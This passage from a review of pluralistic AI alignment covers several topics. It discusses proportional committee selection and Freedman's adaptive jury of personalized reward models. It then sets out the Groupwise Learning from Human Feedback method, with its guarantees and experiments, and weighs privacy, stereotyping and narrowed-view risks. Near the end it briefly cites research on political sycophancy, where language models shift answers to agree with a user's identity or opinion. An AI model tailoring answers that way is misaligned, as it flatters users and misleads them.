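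The proof gives each voter a budget of 1, which she divides between committee members she approves and a reserve at least as large as any single payment. No committee member may receive more than n/k, and the supporters of any losing candidate must have less than n/k in total reserves. Suppose a coalition wants a different set T because each of its members approves more candidates in T than in the committee. Let each member keep paying the candidates who are in both sets and pay her full reserve to each new one she approves. Her payments then add up to at least 1, so the coalition pays at least as much as it has members. But each new candidate in T receives less than n/k, the others receive at most n/k each, and T must contain at least one new candidate. The coalition is therefore too small to deserve that many seats. The hard part is proving that a committee with such payments always exists.

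One committee can satisfy all coalitions, however much they overlap, provided developers have approval ballots and not just pairwise comparisons.

### A jury of personalized reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) addresses a different limitation, which is that people's values change after training. It proposes a three-stage pipeline. The first stage learns a small set of shared reward functions from comparisons that record who made them, and gives each person one weight per function. The weighted functions form that person's reward model. In the second stage, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. In the third, new participants answer some of the original questions. Developers fit only the new participants' weights, which takes far fewer resources than retraining, and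 add their reward models to the jury pool.

The proof of concept used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman specified by hand how much each century's people valued six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and authority, and gave each century two factions. The fitted reward models put 86% to 91% of response pairs in the right order. Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions, under four voting rules. The table gives the number of the answer that won most often in 200 random draws of each jury:

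| | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 (1 under Borda) | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 | 3 |

On two of the questions, the voting rule determined whether the mixed jury chose the 16th century's answer or the 20th century's. The 21st century supplied a third of the mixed jury, but its own jury's answer was never the most frequent winner. Because each vote has only one winner, a jury can represent groups in exact proportion and still never choose an answer that one of them prefers.

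Freedman also bounds how far the jury's values can be from the current population's. The bound adds the error in the fitted weights, the sampling error from having a finite jury, and an allowance for outdated jurors. If values move by at most δ between rounds of recruitment and jurors stay for ω rounds, that allowance is (ω − 1)δ/2. Keeping jurors longer reduces the sampling error by making the jury larger, but it increases the allowance for outdated jurors.

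The experiment gave the reward models the same six moral concerns that generated the simulated people's preferences, so it did not test what happens when people start to care about something the original reward functions do not capture. New weights alone could not correct that gap. The experiment selected jurors at random within each century, and Freedman leaves selection by justified representation to future work.

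## Groupwise learning: one model that answers to every named group

Nash learning guarantees a good average for the whole population, but it may never give a response that only young women prefer. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues published Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), a method that extends the guarantee to every group on a list, including groups that overlap. It produces a group-conditioned policy.

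Their simplest example shows what such a policy can gain. Half of the users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B, and the other half get the reverse. Every fixed lottery has an average welfare of 1/2, because raising the expected utility of one half lowers that of the other half by the same amount. A policy that can choose a response based on which half a user belongs to can give everyone their favorite, for an average of 1. Its distortion (the welfare of the best fixed lottery divided by the welfare of the policy) is 1/2. A distortion below 1 means that the policy does better than any fixed lottery.

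### Why separate training fails

If groups don't overlap, developers can run Nash learning on each group separately. But a young woman belongs to both women and young people, and she can receive only one lottery. If developers give her the women's lottery, only young men receive the young people's lottery, which was designed for young people as a whole. It may suit young men badly, and the women's lottery may suit young women badly.

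Developers could instead train one policy for each combination of memberships, since combinations don't overlap. But K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, which is 1,024 for ten groups and more than a million for twenty. As with the rating datasets, most combinations would have too little data.

### Multigroup learning

GLHF's solution comes from research on predictions, such as estimates of medical risk. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, look for a single predictor that is nearly as accurate on every group as the best model for that group from a fixed class, such as all linear models. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) points out that the class may not contain a model that suits every group, so the predictor may have to combine several.

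This takes little extra data. The number of examples Rothblum and Yona's method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. In *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) extends such results to infinitely many groups. The number of examples then depends on how complex the groups and models are, and Okoroafor proves that no method can do much better in general.

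The main technique goes back to "sleeping experts", which *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) applied to overlapping groups. An expert here is a prediction rule. Each group has an expert that makes predictions only for that group's members and is inactive, or "asleep", otherwise. The algorithm learns how much weight to give each active expert, and does nearly as well on each group as that group's own expert. A group would therefore gain little by leaving to set up, for example, its own lending agency.

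Blum and Lykouris also prove that some goals can't be achieved when groups overlap. One is to keep the average of the false positive and false negative rates low for each group. Suppose two groups share two loan applicants, one of whom would repay, and the lender can't tell which. The lender knows that group 1's nine other members would all default and group 2's nine other members would all repay.

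| | Group 1's average error rate | Group 2's average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approve both applicants | 5% | 50% |
| Reject both applicants | 50% | 5% |

Approving both means wrongly approving one of group 1's ten defaulters, who is also the only defaulter in group 2. Tossing a coin would leave both groups at 27.5%. Average utility avoids this problem because every member counts equally within each of her groups.

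Early algorithms of this kind needed a separate expert for every pair of a group and a model, which is impossible if the class contains infinitely many models. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) uses one learner per group and combines the learners' predictions. In an experiment predicting medical costs, the combined predictor was sometimes more accurate on a group than the best linear model for that group alone, because people in several groups got a blend of models. GLHF has the same structure but combines lotteries instead of predictions.

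### One comparison, several updates

GLHF works on one prompt with a fixed list of responses. It keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. All the lotteries start out as copies of one reference lottery, and none may drift further from it than a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each new user, the algorithm does the following:

1. It mixes the lotteries of all the groups she belongs to, in proportion to their weights (adjusted for step sizes, if these differ).
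2. It draws one response from the mixture and a rival at random from the other responses, and she picks the better one.
3. The winner's score is the loser's share of the two responses' combined probability in the mixture. The loser's score is minus the winner's share. All other responses score zero.
4. In the lottery of each of her groups, it multiplies every response's probability by exp(step size × score), then rescales the lottery and, if necessary, pulls it back within the drift limit.
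5. It multiplies the weight of each of her groups by 1 + step size × the average score of that group's lottery before the update.

Suppose a young woman belongs to two groups, women and young people, which have equal weights. The women's lottery favors A and the young people's favors B. She compares A with B and picks B. The step sizes in the table are the largest that GLHF allows, 1 for lotteries and 1/2 for weights, and the drift limit is not reached:

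| | A | B | C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's lottery before | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Young people's lottery before | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1 |
| Mixture for young women before | 40% | 40% | 20% | – |
| Score | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | – |
| Women's lottery after | 41% | 37% | 22% | 0.9 |
| Young people's lottery after | 9% | 75% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Mixture for young women after | 23% | 58% | 18% | – |

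Both lotteries move toward B, and the young people's lottery gains influence because it already favored B. An older woman's answers will change too, since her mixture includes the women's lottery.

The step sizes shrink as a group accumulates data. At the end, GLHF averages the policies from every round. To answer a new user, it can pick a round at random and use that round's mixture for her groups.

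The weights explain why this protects every group at once. The mixture's average score is always zero. In the example, it is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, so the scores of the two lotteries balance at +0.2 and −0.2, and the total weight stays at 2. If a group's own lottery kept beating the mixture for its members, its weight would grow exponentially. That cannot happen, because the total weight over all groups barely grows. So no group's lottery can be much better for its members than the mixture they get. Each lottery also learns from its members' choices, so no fixed lottery can beat it by much either.

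### What each group is promised

Take any group and any fixed lottery within the drift limit. The lottery's margin over the policy is the share of the group's members who would prefer its answer minus the share who would prefer the policy's. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no lottery's margin in any group exceeds

8 · √(R · H / n) + 8 · R · H / n,

where n is the expected number of comparisons from the group's members, and R is the number of responses minus one. H is the drift limit plus terms that grow with the logarithm of the number of groups and, extremely slowly, with the total number of comparisons.

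With four responses, six groups, a drift limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, a group needs about 194,000 comparisons from its members to bring the bound down to 0.1, which corresponds to a 55–45 vote. With 480 groups it needs about 370,000, so having 80 times as many groups less than doubles the requirement. Small groups increase the total far more. If a group is 1% of the users, getting 194,000 comparisons from its members takes more than 19 million in total. These figures are for a single prompt. The bound is probably pessimistic, since the method did well in experiments with a few thousand people.

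If each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, the guarantee becomes a welfare guarantee. Brodkey and colleagues apply the argument that Gölz and colleagues made for the whole population to each group separately. As the data grow, every group's distortion falls to at most (η/2) · (e^η + 1) / (e^η − 1), where η is the reliability of people's choices. Nash learning achieves the same bound for the whole population. At η = 1 the bound is 1.08, so each group gets at least 92% of the welfare of its best fixed lottery. At η = 4 it is 2.07, and each group is guaranteed only 48%.

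If each person makes only one comparison, no method can improve on this limit in the worst case, because group membership may be unrelated to preferences. Conditioning on membership then doesn't help, and the problem within each group is the same as in the whole population.

The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. Let the shortfall be the difference between what members would get on average from their own favorites and what they get from the group's best fixed lottery. With enough data, the group's welfare under GLHF is below that of its best fixed lottery by at most the shortfall times (distortion limit − 1). Suppose η = 4, so the distortion limit is 2.07, and members would average 0.90 from their own favorites and 0.85 from the best fixed lottery. The group then gets at least 0.85 − 1.07 × 0.05, or about 0.80, so its distortion is at most 1.07. If all members share a favorite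 and the drift limit allows the policy to serve it every time, the distortion approaches 1.

This is a reason to name narrow groups as well as broad ones. In the earlier example where only young women preferred B, a policy that always gives A keeps the promise to women, men, young people and older people. If developers also name young women, that policy breaks the promise to them. GLHF would then have to learn a policy that gives them B and everyone else A.

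Good results for every group don't ensure an equally good result for the population. Brodkey and colleagues describe three equally common types of user who all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains types 1 and 2, and another contains types 2 and 3. If a policy gives A to type 2 and B to the other types, each group averages 1/2 but the population averages 1/3, because type 2 counts in both groups. Developers can prevent this by adding "everyone" to the list of groups.

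### Coffee drinkers and simulated readers

The first of two experiments used ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues treated the ratings as utilities. They set aside 375 people to help choose groups and kept 3,369 for the analysis. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or older, women, people with low to moderate coffee expertise, parents and people who work from home.

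Each person in the training data made one simulated comparison, in which the higher-rated coffee won and a coin toss settled ties. The policies were then tested on other people's ratings. A drift limit of 0.5 from a uniform lottery capped each coffee's probability at about 73%.

For the second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas, which differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Brodkey and colleagues combined separate ratings from the same persona into simulated respondents and used 1,497 of them. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs:

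| | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with "everyone" as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Uniform lottery, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The third row shows the same algorithm run without group memberships, so most of GLHF's advantage over Nash learning comes from conditioning on groups. GLHF also did slightly better than Nash learning for coffee drinkers as a whole, with a distortion of 0.99 against 1.01.

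The uniform lottery is a useful baseline. For the worst-served coffee group, it did better than both methods that learned one lottery for everyone. Those methods improved the overall average but left several groups worse off than choosing a coffee at random would have. GLHF beat the random choice by only 0.04. The uniform lottery did much worse with the answers about the sky, partly because two of the six were false and few respondents liked them best.

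The results held up when the simulated choices were noisy. At η = 4, GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers about the sky, far below the theoretical limit of 2.07. At η = 1 and below, however, GLHF with random pairs did slightly worse than the uniform lottery on coffee. Choosing pairs according to the current policy helped a little. For the answers about the sky, this method matched the result from random pairs with about half as many comparisons.

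The gains probably look larger than they would for typical groups because of how the groups were chosen. Brodkey and colleagues picked the coffee groups by judgment. In the sample they had set aside, the preferences of older people, women and less expert drinkers conflicted with those of the whole sample. They had also explored the coffee data before setting that sample aside, so they call the study exploratory. For the simulated respondents, a fixed rule selected the four subgroups that agreed least with the whole sample, plus a more typical one.

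The experiments also omit the most relevant comparison, which is training separately for each combination of group memberships. This would have been feasible, since the five simulated subgroups create only eight combinations, with about 170 training respondents each. Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage over other methods that use group membership. They add that choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's possible answers, and that the second study measured no human preferences. In both studies, the learned policies were lotteries over a short list of options, not fine-tuned language models.

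### One model, many lotteries

GLHF produces one model, but its lottery can vary with the user's group memberships, so the model needs those memberships as input when it answers. Brodkey and colleagues consider this realistic for assistants that keep accounts, custom instructions and memories. Developers also have to list the groups before training, and a cohesive coalition that isn't listed gets no guarantee. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wanted to discriminate against a group could leave out the information needed to define it.

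The promise concerns welfare and doesn't ensure proportional shares. If a group splits 60–40 between two responses and no recorded membership separates the two sides, the 40% almost never get their favorite under GLHF with enough data and a loose drift limit, just as under Nash learning.

### Privacy and the right to stay silent

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), a taxonomy of the benefits and risks of personalized language models, gives reasons to adapt a model's answers to the person asking. Such a model would better represent people whose values differ from those of the developers or the majority. One earlier system gave mainly Western examples when asked what a wedding looks like, which is little help to someone planning a different kind. But a personalized model also collects more personal information and may sort people into categories without their consent.

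*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) recommends technical protections such as differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person from the data. These protect the training data, but GLHF still needs a user's group memberships to answer her. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) proposes that users choose what to report, and that those who report nothing get at least the performance of a generic model. Developers could adapt this to GLHF by making people who disclose nothing a named group, with the same guarantee as any other.

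Disclosing information can also make people's answers worse, which gives them little reason to do it. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained a model to screen for sleep apnea with and without patients' sex and age group. Adding this information reduced the overall error in the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The model made one adjustment for sex and another for age, much like the separate score bonuses in admissions.

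Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions. Each group should do at least as well as it would with a generic model, and no group should prefer the predictions meant for another. GLHF comes close to meeting both for named groups. In comparisons, no fixed lottery can beat what a named group gets by more than the error margin, and this covers both a generic policy and the lottery served to any other combination of memberships. An intersection that isn't on the list has no such protection, so its members might get better answers by misreporting their age.

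### Stereotypes

Conditioning on identity can also make a model treat people as more typical of their group than they are. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had seven language models predict 1,000 people's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey. Giving GPT-5.1 a demographic profile slightly raised the correlation between its predictions and people's real answers, from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of people, the predictions were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's real answers were. If the predictions were replaced with the answers of a random member of the same group, that figure would be about 50%.

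Some of this is unavoidable. If a model is given only someone's demographics, its best guess is close to the group's typical answer, and most people's actual answers are further from it. When GPT-5.1 was given a conversation with the person instead of a profile, the figure fell to 32%, but the predictions became less accurate than with no information.

Models can also be wrong about the group itself. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) asked 23 models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, with and without a description of the annotators they should imitate. The descriptions moved the models' ratings toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where describing two traits at once made it worse. This casts doubt on the simulated readers in the GLHF study, who differ in the ways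 Claude Haiku predicts people differ.

GLHF itself learns from comparisons made by a group's own members and treats the group's name as an arbitrary label. This removes the model's preconceptions about the group, though they might return if developers put group names in a language model's prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues did. GLHF does not help people whose tastes are unusual for their group, because everyone with the same memberships gets the same lottery.

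The groups don't have to be demographic, however. Coffee expertise and preferred writing style are closer to what users want than age or gender, and users could choose these settings themselves. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of speech models, similarly treats adapting to a speaker's age or gender as appropriate only when someone explicitly asks for it, because inferring preferences from these traits can itself be stereotyping.

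### Narrowed views

If each group gets the answers it likes, its members may rarely see any others. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research on AI-powered search which found that conversation can lead people to look selectively for information and increase polarization, even when the underlying model is meant to be neutral. It isn't clear how much of this happens because the model knows who the user is. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies whether users reveal a political identity and whether they state an opinion, which separates these two possible causes. The problem may also build up over time, which is harder to measure. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how stored memories affect the variety of a model's answers, can't capture this buildup because it uses fixed histories.

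The objection is strong for political questions but weak for questions about coffee or writing style. A rural user who asks about a fuel tax may want to know what city dwellers think, even if she would pick the answer that agrees with her in a comparison. GLHF measures her welfare by that choice. Developers would also have to exclude false answers first, as with proportional sharing.

Developers can choose the list so that only the presentation varies between groups. *Personalisation within bounds* notes that an answer can adapt to a user's culture while staying balanced and describing other views. If every response on the list covers all the main positions on the fuel tax, GLHF can vary the wording, examples and level of detail without hiding any position.

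The drift limit also preserves variety, because it applies to every user's lottery. In the coffee study, it reserved about 27% of the probability for the three coffees other than the most popular one. But more variety means less tailoring. With the answers about the sky, GLHF's worst-group distortion rose from 1.07 at the usual limit of 0.5 to 1.45 at a limit of 0.05, which kept everyone's lottery close to uniform.
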